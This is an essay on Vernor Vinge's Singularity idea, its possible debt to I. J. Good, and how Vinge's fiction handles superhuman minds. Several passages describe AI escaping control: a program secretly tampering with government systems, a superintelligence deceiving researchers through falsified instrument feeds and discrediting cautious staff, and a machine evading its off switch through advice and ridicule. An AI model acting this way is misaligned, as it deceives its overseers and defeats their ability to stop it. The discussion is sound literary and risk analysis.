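But Vinge doesn't explain in the passage how intelligence would get "sufficiently far" beyond ours. People can usually follow someone somewhat cleverer than they are, and a student can check a proof she would never have found. A world run by slightly superhuman minds might be hard to predict and still make sense once explained, as the twenty-first century would to Twain. Only a very large gap in intelligence would put people in the goldfish's place, and Good's explosion would produce one. Vinge therefore had good reason to welcome Good's argument when he wrote the longer paper, whether or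 not he had known it ten years earlier.

### Two accounts to correct

According to the History of Information web entry *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, Vinge called the creation of "the first ultraintelligent machine" the Singularity in the Omni essay, which the entry dates to January 1993. That date is ten years too late; Vinge's own list, the dictionary and the scan all give January 1983. The entry also gives the NASA paper's title as "What is the Singularity?", which is Vinge's heading for the paper's first section.

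The wording is more misleading than the date. "Ultraintelligent machine" is Good's term, so a reader who finds it in a summary of Vinge's essay will naturally conclude that Vinge had read Good. Vinge wrote of "intelligences", which could equally be people with enhanced brains. The wrong date encourages the same conclusion because it places the essay two months before a paper in which Vinge did quote Good. Together, the two mistakes hide the ten-year gap in which he most likely found Good's chapter.

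Brand (2004), in *Bruce Sterling*, a notice for a Long Now Foundation talk, says Vinge introduced the concept in 1984. This is a smaller error, since 1984 is one year after the essay and two years after the panel.

### "I've discovered"

Vinge's most direct statement about Good comes from the 2003 interview. When Blaschke asked whether his idea of the singularity had changed, Vinge first mentioned the panel, then his early stories, starting with "Bookworm, Run!", which Analog printed in 1966. He then said, "I've discovered that a statistician named I.J. Good had a paper" on the subject in the early 1960s, and added that it laid out the ideas very clearly.

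This sounds as if Vinge had the idea himself and later found that someone else had had it first, but it doesn't show when he found out. He had quoted the chapter at length ten years before the interview, so "I've discovered" cannot mean a recent find, and in principle he could have found it as early as 1965. Later in the interview he said that people who think about technical progress run into this problem "for the most part independently". He was talking about people in general, but he evidently saw his own case the same way.

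The Locus interview is a better clue to when Vinge read Good. He said that NASA asked him for a talk in 1992 or 1993 and that he wrote an essay in which he "also tried to look at precursors". Good's chapter is one of the precursors in that essay, and the simplest explanation is that Vinge found it, or at least read it properly, while looking for them. But he may have known the chapter already and included it for that reason.

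In the notes for his 2005 talk, Vinge grouped his references by the ways the Singularity might come about. Good's chapter appears under successful artificial intelligence research, together with *The End of Man?*, a novel by the physicist Hannes Alfvén. "Bookworm, Run!" appears under intelligence amplification, beside Poul Anderson's "Kings Who Die" (1962), the earliest story Vinge knew in which someone links a brain to a computer. On this list, the closest precursor to Vinge's own first attempt at the subject is Anderson's science fiction story, not Good's chapter.

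Good drew on science fiction too. In his 1965 chapter, he mentioned a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. So before the chapter came out, at least one author had imagined a machine that could design its successor. Vinge, who read a great deal of science fiction, could have picked up the second and third steps of the argument from the same kind of story as Good did. If so, their ideas would be similar even if Vinge had never heard of the chapter.

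### The Meta-Golden Rule

The best evidence that Vinge knew of Good early is that he recalled hearing in the 1960s about Good's "Meta-Golden Rule". The rule is that people should treat their inferiors as they would have their superiors treat them. Vinge credited it to Good in the 1993 paper but couldn't find where Good had published it.

The Meta-Golden Rule is not in Good's 1962 essay on the social implications of artificial intelligence, where one might expect it. Good (1980) came closer in *The Chief Entities*, an article for Cosmic Search, a popular magazine about the search for extraterrestrial life. He suggested that "Chief Entities", very old and very intelligent beings, possibly machines, govern the galaxy and keep humanity in something like a zoo. He also imagined people finding elaborate robots on the moon and destroying most of them, which they would do "with a much better conscience"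 if they believed that the robots weren't conscious. He expected fear of retaliation to count for more than ethics in such cases. This puts people between the robots below them and the Chief Entities above them, which is the situation the Meta-Golden Rule addresses, but Good did not state the rule.

The article had a long history, and the rule may come from an earlier version. Good gave a talk, "The Human Preserve", at a symposium on extraterrestrial life in May 1964, and Spaceflight, the magazine of the British Interplanetary Society, printed it in September 1965. The Listener, the BBC's weekly, ran "Life Outside the Earth" in June 1965. "The Cosmic Club" followed in 1968 and a longer version of "The Chief Entities" in April 1969. Good shortened the 1969 text for Cosmic Search and could have cut the rule then. These four articles are the best places to look for it, because they come from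 the right decade and deal with superior and inferior beings.

In the 1980 version, Good also restated his argument for an intelligence explosion in a short paragraph. If the versions from the 1960s contain the same paragraph, whoever told Vinge about the rule had probably read the argument too, a few pages away. Vinge could also have read the 1980 version himself. It came out two years before the panel, in a magazine on a subject that science fiction writers tend to follow.

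Vinge could also have attached the wrong name to the rule. Several lawyers and writers proposed principles for dealing with aliens in the 1950s and 1960s. *Xenology* (Freitas, 1979) has a table of dozens of these principles, dating from the Mahabharata to 1977, and Good does not appear in it. The best known came from Andrew Haley, a Washington lawyer who spoke on what he called "metalaw" at an astronautical congress in Rome in 1956. Time reported his speech, so it reached far more people than most work on space law.

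Haley's rule was to do unto others as they would have you do unto them. Freitas explains that Haley feared following the ordinary golden rule might kill a being whose needs were very different from ours. Someone who half remembered "metalaw" and the golden rule twenty-five years later could well come up with a "Meta-Golden Rule". But Haley wanted people to find out what the other party wished for, whatever its rank, while the rule Vinge remembered depends entirely on rank.

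That part is ancient, since Seneca gave nearly the same advice about the treatment of slaves in the forty-seventh of his letters to Lucilius. Good may have added only the name and the application to aliens or machines. If so, the rule would be harder to find, because he could have mentioned it as a joke in a talk or a conversation. That would fit with Vinge's having spoken of hearing about it. Vinge's memory is fair evidence that he knew who Good was by the end of the 1960s, but much weaker evidence that he had read about the ultraintelligent machine.

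### Three possible histories

The first possibility is that Vinge read the chapter between 1965 and 1982. This would explain why he connected Good with the 1960s, and he could easily have found the volume in a library while training as a mathematician or teaching at a university. But he would then have had to forget the chapter so thoroughly that he could later describe it as a discovery. He would also have had to forget it selectively, because the Omni passage leaves out the most memorable idea in Good's paragraph, the step from a clever machine to a cleverer one, and its main claim is one that Good made only in passing. Since "Bookworm, Run!" was in print by March 1966, Vinge was almost certainly thinking about greater-than-human minds before he could have seen the book.

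Vinge may also have picked up the argument secondhand, from Clarke's article, a colleague, or Minsky or Moravec in Pittsburgh. That would explain the remembered rule, the general similarity and the absence of Good's wording, and Vinge came close to saying this when he told Locus that others had been talking about these ideas earlier. But the explanation would fit almost any evidence. Supporting it would take a detail that a particular source passed on, such as Clarke's chain reaction or the last invention, and the Omni passage has none.

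The remaining possibility is that Vinge reached the idea by himself and found Good afterwards. This fits what he said in 2003, the early story, the search for precursors, and the Omni passage, which starts from a novelist's difficulty rather than an engineer's. Vinge's openness about his sources also supports it. He credited von Neumann with the word and Good with the argument, and nobody who wanted to hide a debt would have quoted the chapter at length. He could still have been honestly mistaken, since people often forget where they first met an idea. Even if he reached the idea by himself, he was working with ideas about superhuman minds that were common in science fiction and artificial intelligence.

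Vinge most likely worked out the barrier to prediction on his own, from this common stock of ideas, while knowing of Good at most as the author of a clever rule. He then probably read the chapter between 1983 and early 1993, more likely towards the end of that period. The evidence for this account is reasonable but not strong, and one document could overturn it.

A letter or marked photocopy from before 1983 would establish that Vinge had read Good by then. A recording of the Pittsburgh panel would show whether anybody mentioned Good there, and one of Good's phrases elsewhere on the Omni page would count heavily against independent discovery. If one of the articles from the 1960s mentioned the Meta-Golden Rule next to the intelligence explosion, it would be much more plausible that Vinge learned of Good's ideas second-hand, though this would not prove that he had read the article. His correspondence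 from 1992, when he was preparing the NASA talk, would be the most useful find. If he was asking friends then who else had thought of the idea, he had probably not yet read Good's chapter.

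## How did Vinge's fiction from 1966 to 1986 treat minds greater than human?

Vinge was writing about superhuman minds about twenty years before the Omni essay, so his fiction is the best record of what he thought about them before he quoted Good. In most of these stories, the greater mind is a person, or in one case a chimpanzee, linked to computers. Good's argument was about machines that design better machines, which Vinge touched on only occasionally.

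### "Bookworm, Run!"

Vinge wrote "Bookworm, Run!" in 1962, as a high school senior, according to his introduction to the story, which appears on Barnes & Noble's page for *The Collected Stories of Vernor Vinge*. That was three years before Good's chapter, though Analog did not print the story until March 1966. Vinge wanted to write about the first man with a direct link between his mind and a computer. He believed that technological success ultimately rests on intelligence, and he wondered what would happen if people used technology to increase or create it. He chose to write about increasing it. Memory seemed to him a matter of retrieving information, and he saw no reason why hardware couldn't help with reasoning as well.

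The hero is Norman Simmons, a chimpanzee whose brain works together with an optical computer hidden in a maze of military tunnels in Michigan. Scientists used the government's central archive to program this computer, and the cable between the two machines accidentally stayed connected. Norman copies the entire archive, finds that the penalty for knowing its secrets is death, and runs for Canada.

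Vinge gave the chimpanzee, who can recall a fact in about a tenth of a second, far more knowledge than any person has. The chimpanzee has already erased his computer's location from the archive so that the army cannot find it. But he has the emotional maturity of a nine-year-old, and most of the secrets mean nothing to him. He shows a child's judgment when he tries to hitchhike without realising that a talking chimpanzee will attract attention.

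Norman's knowledge grows very fast but only up to a limit, and he doesn't use it to build himself a better brain. The archive normally supplies about 10<sup>10</sup> bits a day. Once Norman gets in, the daily figure climbs past 10<sup>12</sup> and then to 10<sup>14</sup>, until he has taken all of the roughly 10<sup>15</sup> bits it holds. A review on The Alexandrian, a website that covered nearly all of Vinge's fiction, describes the story as an early Singularity, with explosive and essentially infinite growth in personal knowledge, but Vinge's figures don't support that.

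General Pederson commands the tunnels. Dunbar, the scientist who works with Norman, tells him that the chimpanzee is as loyal as a human child and that nobody is to blame for what happened. Pederson answers that this makes matters worse, because a situation that is nobody's fault is beyond human control. He then asks about the next stage of the project: "What're the humans we try this on going to be like?" Good's docility clause would not have helped Pederson, because Norman is docile by any ordinary standard and the government still lost control of all its secrets through one forgotten cable.

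### The story that Campbell turned down

Vinge originally planned a human hero, with chimpanzees only in the preliminary experiments. When he described the plot to his younger sister, she said that apart from the chimpanzee it sounded "pretty dull". He wrote the chimpanzee's story first and meant to write the important one, about the human, once he was famous, but never did.

Norman's case shows why characters smarter than humans were so hard to write. A chimpanzee with a computer's help ends up somewhere near a clever child, whom most authors can imagine. A person with the same help ends up far smarter than the author, who would have to be just as smart to know what that person would think. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI, later called this "Vinge's Law", which holds that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors.

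John W. Campbell, the editor who had bought "Bookworm, Run!" for Analog, told Vinge much the same thing. His reply circulates in more than one wording. The web page *YouCannotWriteThatStory* gives it as "You can't write that story. I can't write that story. Nobody can!" The best source is Vinge's note in his 1987 collection *True Names and Other Dangers*, reprinted on the web page *Vinge law*, where the letter begins, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." According to the note, Campbell was rejecting "something similar" to the sequel, so the common story that he turned down the sequel itself is slightly wrong.

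Vinge quoted only the opening of the letter. Campbell may have meant only that he would not buy the story, as *YouCannotWriteThatStory* suggests, but Vinge took a much larger lesson from it. He wrote in the note that a straightforward extrapolation of technology had dropped him over an abyss, then described the singularity in nearly the same words as in Omni. He wrote the note two decades after the story, so it is poor evidence that he saw the abyss as a teenager.

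Vinge concluded that writers should keep their supermen offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that writers could also show a superman who has gone senile.

Campbell's objection applies mainly to writing a superior mind from the inside. *Vinge law* uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to explain this limit. Anyone who could predict its every move could play as well as it does, but a weak player can still predict that it will win. Similarly, an author who cannot reproduce a superman's reasoning can still describe what the superman achieves, provided the author knows what the superman wants. A forecaster is in a worse position because he does not know what a superhuman mind will want.

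### "True Names"

Vinge eventually wrote about amplified humans in *True Names* (1981), which he finished in January 1980. The government catches Roger Pollack, a novelist who is secretly a hacker, and forces him to hunt for the Mailman, a stranger who is quietly taking over its computers. Pollack and a fellow hacker, Erythrina, get access to federal systems and seize processors across North America, then in Europe and Asia. The volume of data nearly destroys them, but they survive by letting the computers sort it first, much as parts of the brain process what the eyes take in before a person is aware of it. Pollack can then follow more than 300 million lives at once, and his old self is "an insect wandering in the cathedral his mind had become".

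Vinge got round Campbell's objection mostly by making Pollack and Erythrina fast and well informed. An author can spend a week on a manoeuvre that his character works out in a millisecond. *Vinge law* credits Larry Niven, another science fiction writer, with a similar observation. Their motives remain human. Pollack and Erythrina calculate that to rule the world they would have to destroy at least four major cities, find that neither can bring themselves to do it, and give up their power. Afterwards, Pollack's time as a god seems to him like a fuzzy dream, and he feels like a fish trying to imagine what a man in an aeroplane feels.

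Vinge says their minds have grown beyond human understanding, but any reader can follow the one decision that matters. This portrayal is closer to what he later called weak superhumanity (a mind of human quality that runs much faster) than to strong superhumanity (a mind that also differs in quality).

The Mailman turns out to be a program. About ten years earlier, a team at the National Security Agency had tried to automate the protection of computer systems. They wrote a small core program that would run inside large systems and gradually grow in power and awareness, whatever mistakes its operators made. Their managers cancelled the project, but somebody left a copy behind. It grew as the networks grew, but it needed hours of processing for a few seconds of awareness, so the Mailman usually took a day or two to answer a message.

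Erythrina estimates that the Mailman had been self-aware for only fifteen or twenty hours in several years of running. If "several" means at least three, it ran for more than a thousand hours for each hour of awareness. Although it thought far more slowly than a person, it nearly won, because nobody was watching it and fast ordinary programs, including a simulated personality that fought Pollack in real time, worked for it. When the government looked, it found tampering in about 30 percent of the decision-making programs it could check.

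The Mailman had not rebelled, either. Erythrina explains that it did what its designers had built it to do, which was to protect the system from everyone, including its owners. The NSA team had deliberately made a machine that would carry on regardless of its operators, the opposite of Good's docile machine.

Erythrina is an old woman who has had a stroke and whose attention wanders, much like the senile superman of Vinge's note. She has been copying herself into the kernel a little at a time. She tells Pollack that she will be slow like the Mailman, "At least till I design faster processors". This is the closest the story comes to Good's argument, since a mind that designs faster hardware for itself can design the next hardware sooner, but Vinge doesn't develop the idea. Pollack thinks that every race must pass through a few years or decades when its future depends on the goodwill of one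 or two persons, and he is thankful that the person is Erythrina.

Computer scientists took a different lesson from the novella. Abbate says in *True Risks* that it inspired a generation of them to think about life online in new ways.

### Minsky on wishes

In his afterword to the 1984 edition of *True Names*, Marvin Minsky predicted that programming as people knew it would end. Users would express their intentions in ordinary ways, and immense programs that understood them would write the code. He thought this would bring serious risks.

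One is self-deception. Minsky thought that nobody has a single, consistent set of wishes, so people are wrong when they say they know what they want and merely can't express it clearly. A machine could therefore understand every instruction perfectly and still receive instructions that conflict.

Another risk comes from letting the machine choose its methods. The more methods it may use, the more can go wrong, and its owners may not notice that it has misread their goals until it is too late. Minsky compared this to "The Monkey's Paw", W. W. Jacobs's story about wishes that come true in horrible ways.

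He thought the ultimate risk was programs that make themselves more and more powerful through learning and "self-evolution". People would want such programs for their power, and to avoid working out their own desires. He suggested that someone with three wishes might well begin with "Tell me, please, what is it that I want the most!" With machines this powerful, "the slightest accident of careless design" would be enough to make them put their own goals ahead of ours. Minsky (1984), in his *"Society of Mind" version of epilogue to Vernor Vinge's novel, "True Names"*, gave the same warnings but put the choice of means before self-deception.

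The docility Good had asked for would not remove the first two risks, because a docile machine could faithfully carry out a wish that its owner had misunderstood or worded badly. The wish to be told what to wish for has the same weakness as Good's idea of asking an ultraintelligent machine for the answers to ethics, since the person asking cannot check the reply. Minsky was less convincing about the final risk, because his examples came from fiction and he gave no argument that a slight accident would be enough.

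Minsky also seems to have misread the Mailman, which he listed as a machine with "motives of its very own". According to Erythrina, its designers gave it its motive, so it is a better example of a machine that misinterprets its designers' wishes than of one with new desires. It is much more like the robots in Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands", also on Minsky's list, which set out to protect people from themselves.

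### Two novels that skip the Singularity

*The Peace War* (1984) postpones the Singularity. An authority controls the planet with "bobbles", which Reactor's *Murder in deep time* (2009) describes as impenetrable mirrored spheres around a piece of space. Time stops inside them. The authority also suppresses other technology, until a group of independent inventors defeats it, which lets progress resume. PaperBackSwap adds a global plague to the reasons for the delay. The plague and the technological monopoly take the place of the nuclear war in the Omni essay.

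In the sequel, *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), people who were inside bobbles come out to find everyone else gone. The survivors travel forward millions of years in stasis, gathering others as they emerge, hoping to have enough people and machines to restart civilisation. During one jump somebody strands a leader of the colony outside, where she dies, and a detective has to find out who did it.

Readers of a detective story expect to learn what happened. Vinge's detective can solve the murder because the suspects are ordinary people with ordinary motives, but he cannot explain the disappearance of the human race. According to TV Tropes, the survivors consider a final war, hostile aliens and the Singularity, but they have no clear evidence for any of them. Vinge leaves this larger mystery unsolved, which illustrates the Omni essay's claim that people would no longer understand the world.

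The novel also strengthens Vinge's claim in Omni that people living before the Singularity could not see past it. The survivors live after it and still cannot say what it was, although people can usually explain even an unpredicted event afterwards. Those who entered stasis latest come closest to understanding it. One group of them was working on a way to distil antimatter from the sun, and people only two years further on found such projects boring. The change becomes incomprehensible gradually, which fits Moravec's view that it would look smooth to anyone who took part in it.

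But the plot gives little reason to think the Singularity would be unintelligible. The survivors missed the event, and nobody who took part left them an explanation. An ordinary event could be just as baffling under those conditions. Archaeologists, for example, still argue about why people no cleverer than themselves abandoned some ancient cities. The survivors cannot even tell whether humanity became something greater or died out. SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* prefers the hopeful reading and compares the empty Earth to a playground that an evolving humanity has left behind.

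The Pittsburgh panel and the Omni essay both came before *Marooned in Realtime*, which Reactor calls the book that introduced the idea of the Singularity. Vinge later kept part of his fictional world out of the Singularity's reach by dividing it by place, into the Zones of Thought, rather than by time, as in these two novels.

### Amplification or design?

In Lightspeed's interview *Vernor Vinge*, Vinge said that intelligence amplification was in many ways the most attractive path to the Singularity, because people would get to take part in it directly. It also suits a novelist, because readers can follow Pollack, who has a garden and fears prison, into the network and back, whereas Good's ultraintelligent machine has no human past they can relate to.

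Amplification also changes the problem of control. In his docility clause, Good assumes that the machine is separate from the owners who keep it in check, but an amplified person is both machine and owner. Pederson's question about the humans in his project and Pollack's relief about Erythrina are both about what sort of person gets the power and whether that person would give it up.

Machines that help make better machines appear only in passing in these stories, and none of the examples goes as far as an intelligence explosion. In "Bookworm, Run!" the scientists need the archive's computer to program Norman's, which is in theory the better of the two, but people remain in charge of the work. The Mailman's kernel grows by itself, partly because the networks around it become more powerful. Erythrina expects to design her own processors.

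By January 1980 Vinge had written about a program that grows in awareness and a mind that plans to improve its own hardware. The lack of self-improvement in the Omni passage three years later is therefore weak evidence that he had not yet read Good. The 1962 date of "Bookworm, Run!" is better evidence that he started independently.

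## How do the zones in A Fire Upon the Deep let Vinge write around superintelligence?

Vinge got around the difficulty he had described in Omni by changing the laws of physics. In *A Fire Upon the Deep*, which Tor published in April 1992, how intelligent anything can be depends on where in the galaxy it is. Superhuman minds live near the edge and cannot work further in, where people live, so Vinge could write about people without explaining why the machines had not taken over. The novel, which came out a year before the NASA paper, also describes in some detail how careful people might lose control of a mind greater than their own.

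### Why a galaxy is harder than a planet

Other writers had the same difficulty. Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, which introduces an interview with Vinge, contrasts older epics with more recent science fiction. Isaac Asimov's Foundation trilogy and Frank Herbert's Dune series put familiar human beings thousands of years in the future, but many of the leading writers who came later would not speculate more than 20 years ahead.

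Vinge told Blaschke how authors usually avoid writing about superintelligence. They can have an enormous disaster knock civilisation back to a lower level of technology, assume that superhuman intelligence has not come along, or have something forcibly keep it out of the story. Vinge had already tried some of these methods, with the plague in *The Peace War* and the Singularity that everyone misses in *Marooned in Realtime*. The SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* entry adds a few more, such as a ban on artificial intelligence, as in *Dune*, or central characters whom the change has passed by.

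These devices can work in a story about one planet, but they are much harder to use in a galaxy full of alien races, because every race would need its own disaster or its own ban. If there were a million technological races and something stopped 99 out of every hundred, ten thousand would still build superhuman minds, and one hostile mind might be enough to overrun everybody else. Vinge told Blaschke that he found it hard to imagine a plausible interstellar civilisation that had not yet had its Singularity, and that writing about one took "some almost fantastical assumptions". A physical limit at least stops every race in a region at once, including those that want to get past it.

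### The four zones

In *Chapter 8* of the novel, Ravna Bergsndot, a human librarian, explains the zones to Pham Nuwen, a spaceman who grew up among slower-than-light traders. The zones roughly follow the distribution of the galaxy's mass, with the strictest limits at the centre:

| Zone | Location | Thought and automation | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unthinking Depths | The galactic core and its surroundings | Even human-level intelligence fails | A crew that strays in has almost no hope of getting out |
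| Slow Zone | Further out, including Earth | Human-level minds and ordinary computers, but nothing superhuman | Slower than light |
| Beyond | About four-fifths of the way out, and well above and below the disc | Conscious machines, with better automation further from the core | Faster than light |
| Transcend | The tips of the spiral arms and the dark between galaxies | Superhuman minds, which people in the Beyond call Powers | Faster than light |

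The limits apply to brains as well as computers. According to EBSCO's summary of the novel, travellers become less intelligent as they approach the Unthinking Depths. Conditions also vary within each zone. Ravna works at Relay, a trading and communications centre in the Middle Beyond, where links between minds and computers work badly. Visitors from the High Beyond still wear their headbands there because they don't like to give them up. Only the nearly sentient factories near the top of the Beyond can make antigravity fabric, but the fabric still works lower down, so people in the Middle Beyond can buy and use technology they could never make.

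This is why Vinge called the zones "a very tunable restriction on progress" when he spoke to Blaschke. He can make the machines in a scene more or less capable by moving the scene outwards or inwards, and he can put a crew in danger by letting their ship slip across a border. A disaster gives the author much less control, because it sets everybody back at once and the author then has to explain why they don't recover.

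How the zones affect matter is less clear. Clute's *Introduction* (2020) to a later edition describes atomic interactions as faster in the Slow Zone than in the Depths. *Re: Review of Vinge's Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a mailing list post, reports that Vinge had suggested the zones were limits on computation itself. On either account, a machine can't use its intelligence to escape the limit, as it might by persuading a guard or finding a loophole in a law, because entering the Slow Zone takes away the intelligence it would need.

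Vinge gave machine intelligence an upper limit, which Good had thought unlikely in 1962, and made that limit depend on location. In the Slow Zone, an intelligence explosion would stop at the local limit, however good the machines were at designing their successors.

Clute traces the idea of physical laws that vary with location to Poul Anderson's novel *Brain Wave* (1954), so a Strange Horizons review was too generous in calling it "genuinely new and unique". In Anderson's novel, the solar system leaves a region of space that has always hampered electrical and chemical processes, and everyone on Earth becomes far more intelligent. Anderson changes the limit once, for everybody, while Vinge puts regions with different limits side by side and lets ships and messages pass between them.

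### "The Blabber"

The zones first appeared in Vinge's novella "The Blabber". Vinge (1993), in *Bibliography for Vernor Vinge*, dates it to November 1988, in his collection *Threats and Other Promises*. Brown (2017), in *A Book To Make You Fall in Love with Science Fiction*, remembers finding it in the winter 1988 issue of New Destinies, a magazine in paperback form. The novella is set on a human colony just inside the Slow Zone, where traders from the Beyond arrive to exchange advanced technology for human cultural artefacts. In Brown's outline, superhuman beings live in the Beyond and there is no Transcend. Vinge may have separated the Transcend from the Beyond later, or Brown may have merged them.

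Vinge had the idea of the zones slightly before he wrote the novella "The Blabber." He says in *Behind the Scenes of A Fire Upon the Deep* that he wrote the novella over the Christmas break of 1987–88, after he had worked out most of the background but before he knew the details of the novel. That puts the invention of the zones within a year or two of *Marooned in Realtime*. Although Vinge wrote "The Blabber" first, it takes place several thousand years after the novel, as Kincaid points out in *In Deep*, his interview with Vinge.

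Vinge also said in Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens* that one could claim his 1976 novel *The Witling* for the series, because its setting would fit right at the border between zones. But he said he would have to revise it a little first, so the connection is hindsight and doesn't show that he had thought of the zones by 1976.

### How the researchers lose control

The novel opens just inside the Transcend. Researchers from the Straumli Realm, a young human civilisation, have found an archive billions of years old and hope it will make them rich. They think of it as a library. It isn't alive and has no working machinery of its own, and they plan to study it with their own computers and take only what looks safe. They follow some of its instructions for building something and revive the Blight, a superhuman mind that takes over whole civilisations and uses their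 people as puppets.

In Chapter 8, Pham asks how the researchers managed to fail. They had put their laboratory far from anyone else. They were apparently repeating an earlier experiment, and could stop as soon as their results differed from the records.

Ravna doesn't know what happened at the laboratory, but she can guess from a hundred similar cases. The recipe probably had steps that the researchers could more or less follow. The early steps gave them better computers than anything in the Beyond, and these seemed to behave well. Some of the programs approached or passed human complexity, so the researchers isolated them, but something leaked onto the laboratory's local network and began to distort the information there. The researchers then had no chance, because the network made the most cautious people look incompetent and reported threats that did not exist. In response, the staff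 built more powerful devices with fewer safeguards. Ravna thinks the machine may have killed or rewritten the researchers even before it was superhuman.

The lines quoted from the novel's *Prologue* differ slightly on the timing. The local network has already become superhuman, almost without anyone noticing, and it will feed the researchers lies on every camera until it is ready. But in both versions the researchers lose when they can no longer trust their instruments. Their power to stop the experiment is useless by then because they can't tell that something has gone wrong.

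Good's docility clause has the same problem. According to Blueshell, an alien trader, the archives are full of recipes for using the Transcend safely. Nobody can examine them properly outside the Transcend, and when people run them there, on the devices the recipes describe, the recipes become sentient. The Straumli researchers therefore have what Good asked for, a superhuman mind's instructions for handling a superhuman mind, but only another such mind could check them.

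The slow takeover also resembles Good's 1970 account of how a machine might get round its off switch by giving advice and having its opponents ridiculed. There is no sign that Vinge knew that paper. Anyone who asks how a mind that can't act physically could defeat its owners will probably reach the same answer, since at first it can only give them information.

Vinge later objected in the NASA paper that a machine of the kind Good described would not be humanity's tool. In the novel, the Straumli researchers treat the archive as a tool to the end, but it ends up using them and their compatriots. Blueshell visited their home world shortly after the takeover and noticed that certain officials behaved as if they were "somebody's, um, fingers".

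But the comparison is not entirely fair to Good. He imagined people building a machine to their own design, whereas the Straumli researchers install one that somebody else designed, and that was made malign long before they arrived. Their mistake is closer to running an unknown program that promises treasure. Vinge told Gizmodo that one could call the Blight a bad Singularity, or say that something bad happened long ago and the humans got caught up in it. On the second reading, the Blight is little evidence of what a machine would do if its builders had tried to make it docile.

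Ravna doesn't think disaster was certain either. She blames bad luck and criminal incompetence, and says that few of the dangers up there are actively evil. About a third of her subject, which she calls Applied Theology, covers how to work near superhuman minds and survive. Some of the researchers suspected what was happening, hid their suspicions from the machine while they planned their escape, and escaped with part of the recipe. Vinge needed survivors for his story, so their success is poor evidence that he thought people could outwit such a machine.

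The novel gives a better reason why people would keep trying. Blueshell says that the side with the better computers can win almost any economic or military competition, and the best computers work only near the top of the Beyond and in the Transcend. A cautious civilisation that stays lower down leaves the advantage to its rivals. Cade made a similar argument in 1966, that nations have to hand over power to machines because other nations will.

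### The Powers, and a villain small enough to write about

Most of the superhuman minds in the novel, called Powers, are nothing like the Blight. Ravna says that some are malevolent, some playful and some indifferent. Almost all of them have better things to do than exterminate "cockroaches in the wild". Vinge told Gizmodo that there were even beings like superintelligent plants. A Power usually loses interest in the Beyond quickly. It may trade or talk with the people there for a while, but then it falls silent, and nobody below can tell whether it has died or moved on.

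The Powers' loss of interest is useful to a novelist, because a Power that stayed interested would soon decide everything that happened. The zones alone don't prevent that. Old One, the Power with the largest part in the story, cannot bring its whole mind down to Relay, but it can speak and act there through Pham, whom it has had rebuilt from an old corpse. Vinge therefore needed the Powers to be mostly indifferent as well as unable to descend.

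Ravna compares people to animals and asks, "How long must a fish study to understand human motivation?" This is Vinge's goldfish comparison again. People treat animals in many ways, some kind and some genocidal, and Ravna expects each to have a million variations in the Transcend. Without the zones, she says, minds at the human level would probably not exist.

She is surely right that indifference wouldn't be enough to keep people safe. People don't hate most of the animals they drive out when they build a road. A Power with no interest in human beings could likewise destroy them if it wanted the space or materials. Clarke had compared people in a machine civilisation to the Amish, whose neighbours leave them alone, but Ravna's people are safe mostly because the Powers can't enter their part of the galaxy.

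Vinge still had to put at least one superhuman mind in the middle of the plot. He acknowledged the difficulty before the prologue, with the lines "How to explain? How to describe? Even the omniscient viewpoint quails." *An Expert Review of A Fire Upon The Deep*, a blog post, reads this as Vinge himself wondering how to narrate characters who have passed through a Singularity. That reading is plausible, since no character is there to say the lines.

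Vinge chose an unimpressive superintelligence, the Blight. He told Gizmodo that it was "not a high performance superbeing" but a "bottom feeder", one of the few that try to make a living at the boundary between the Transcend and the lower zones. It wants territory and slaves, so a reader can follow what it does without understanding how it thinks. Vinge could not describe what the more advanced Powers want, and he kept them out of sight.

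Vinge also needed a reason why the better Powers don't deal with the Blight. In the same interview, he paraphrased the reply that one of them gives. The Power compares itself to a homeowner whose neighbour is poisoning the plants, which represent the people of the Beyond. It could help, but it isn't willing to get into a shooting match with the neighbour, so the humans will have to put up with him.

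### The boundary as a weapon

The survivors from the laboratory crash on a planet at the bottom of the Beyond. Their ship carries the Countermeasure, which somebody made long ago to fight the Blight. Ravna and Pham reach the planet before the Blight's fleet, and Pham, whose mind now contains fragments of the dead Old One, activates the Countermeasure. The Slow Zone then surges outwards through the Beyond and swallows the Blight.

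In a 1999 interview with the libertarian newsletter Prometheus, Vinge explained that a superhuman mind entering the Slow Zone has to die, suspend its operations or become dumber. The Countermeasure can therefore stop the Blight by altering the space around it until it can no longer think well enough to be dangerous, without anyone persuading it to behave or locking it up.

The defence is extremely destructive because it affects all minds alike. Every civilisation in its path that depends on faster-than-light ships or conscious machines loses them. EBSCO's summary says, mildly, that a substantial piece of high civilisation has been set back for a time. SuperSummary, a study guide, describes many destroyed civilisations and trillions of deaths. The heroes are also stranded, because the planet is now in the Slow Zone. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel "bracingly chill in its ultimate implications",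 and the ending supports that description even though the right side wins.

People don't save themselves, either. They carry the Countermeasure to where someone can use it, but they didn't design it, and Pham acts on knowledge that Old One left in his head and that he only partly understands. In a strange version of Good's hope, one superhuman mind tells people how to control another. They have to trust it because they can't check what it tells them. It turns out to have been on their side, but Vinge gives no general method for finding that out beforehand.

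The surge also raises doubts about the "natural protection" that Ravna described. If somebody could build a device that moves the boundary, the boundary itself may be artificial. In its 1992 review of *A Fire Upon the Deep*, Kirkus Reviews assumes that an unknown being or force partitioned the universe, although Vinge leaves this open. If Kirkus is right, people owe their existence to the goodwill or indifference of a mind far beyond the Powers, and physics protects them only as long as that mind leaves the zones alone.

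### How much Vinge conceded

Vinge never claimed that the zones were realistic. He told Gizmodo that they rested on a "magical" assumption, and he called them "just a fiction to make these stories possible" in *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009). Clute praises the result as a galaxy "truly fit for stories to be told within", which accurately describes the zones' purpose.

Vinge accepted that the Singularity might never happen, even without a change in physics. He told Prometheus that the great unknown was whether hardware would keep improving and whether anyone would achieve superhuman intelligence at all. If not, he thought, people in about 70 years would look back on the technophiles' predictions as "failed dreams". He used the phrase in *A Deepness in the Sky* (1999), a prequel set entirely in the Slow Zone, where people have travelled between the stars for thousands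 of years without ever building a superhuman mind. Reactor's *A Deepness in the Sky, the Tragical History of Pham Nuwen* (2008) calls the prequel a tragedy because readers of the earlier novel know about the zones and the characters don't.

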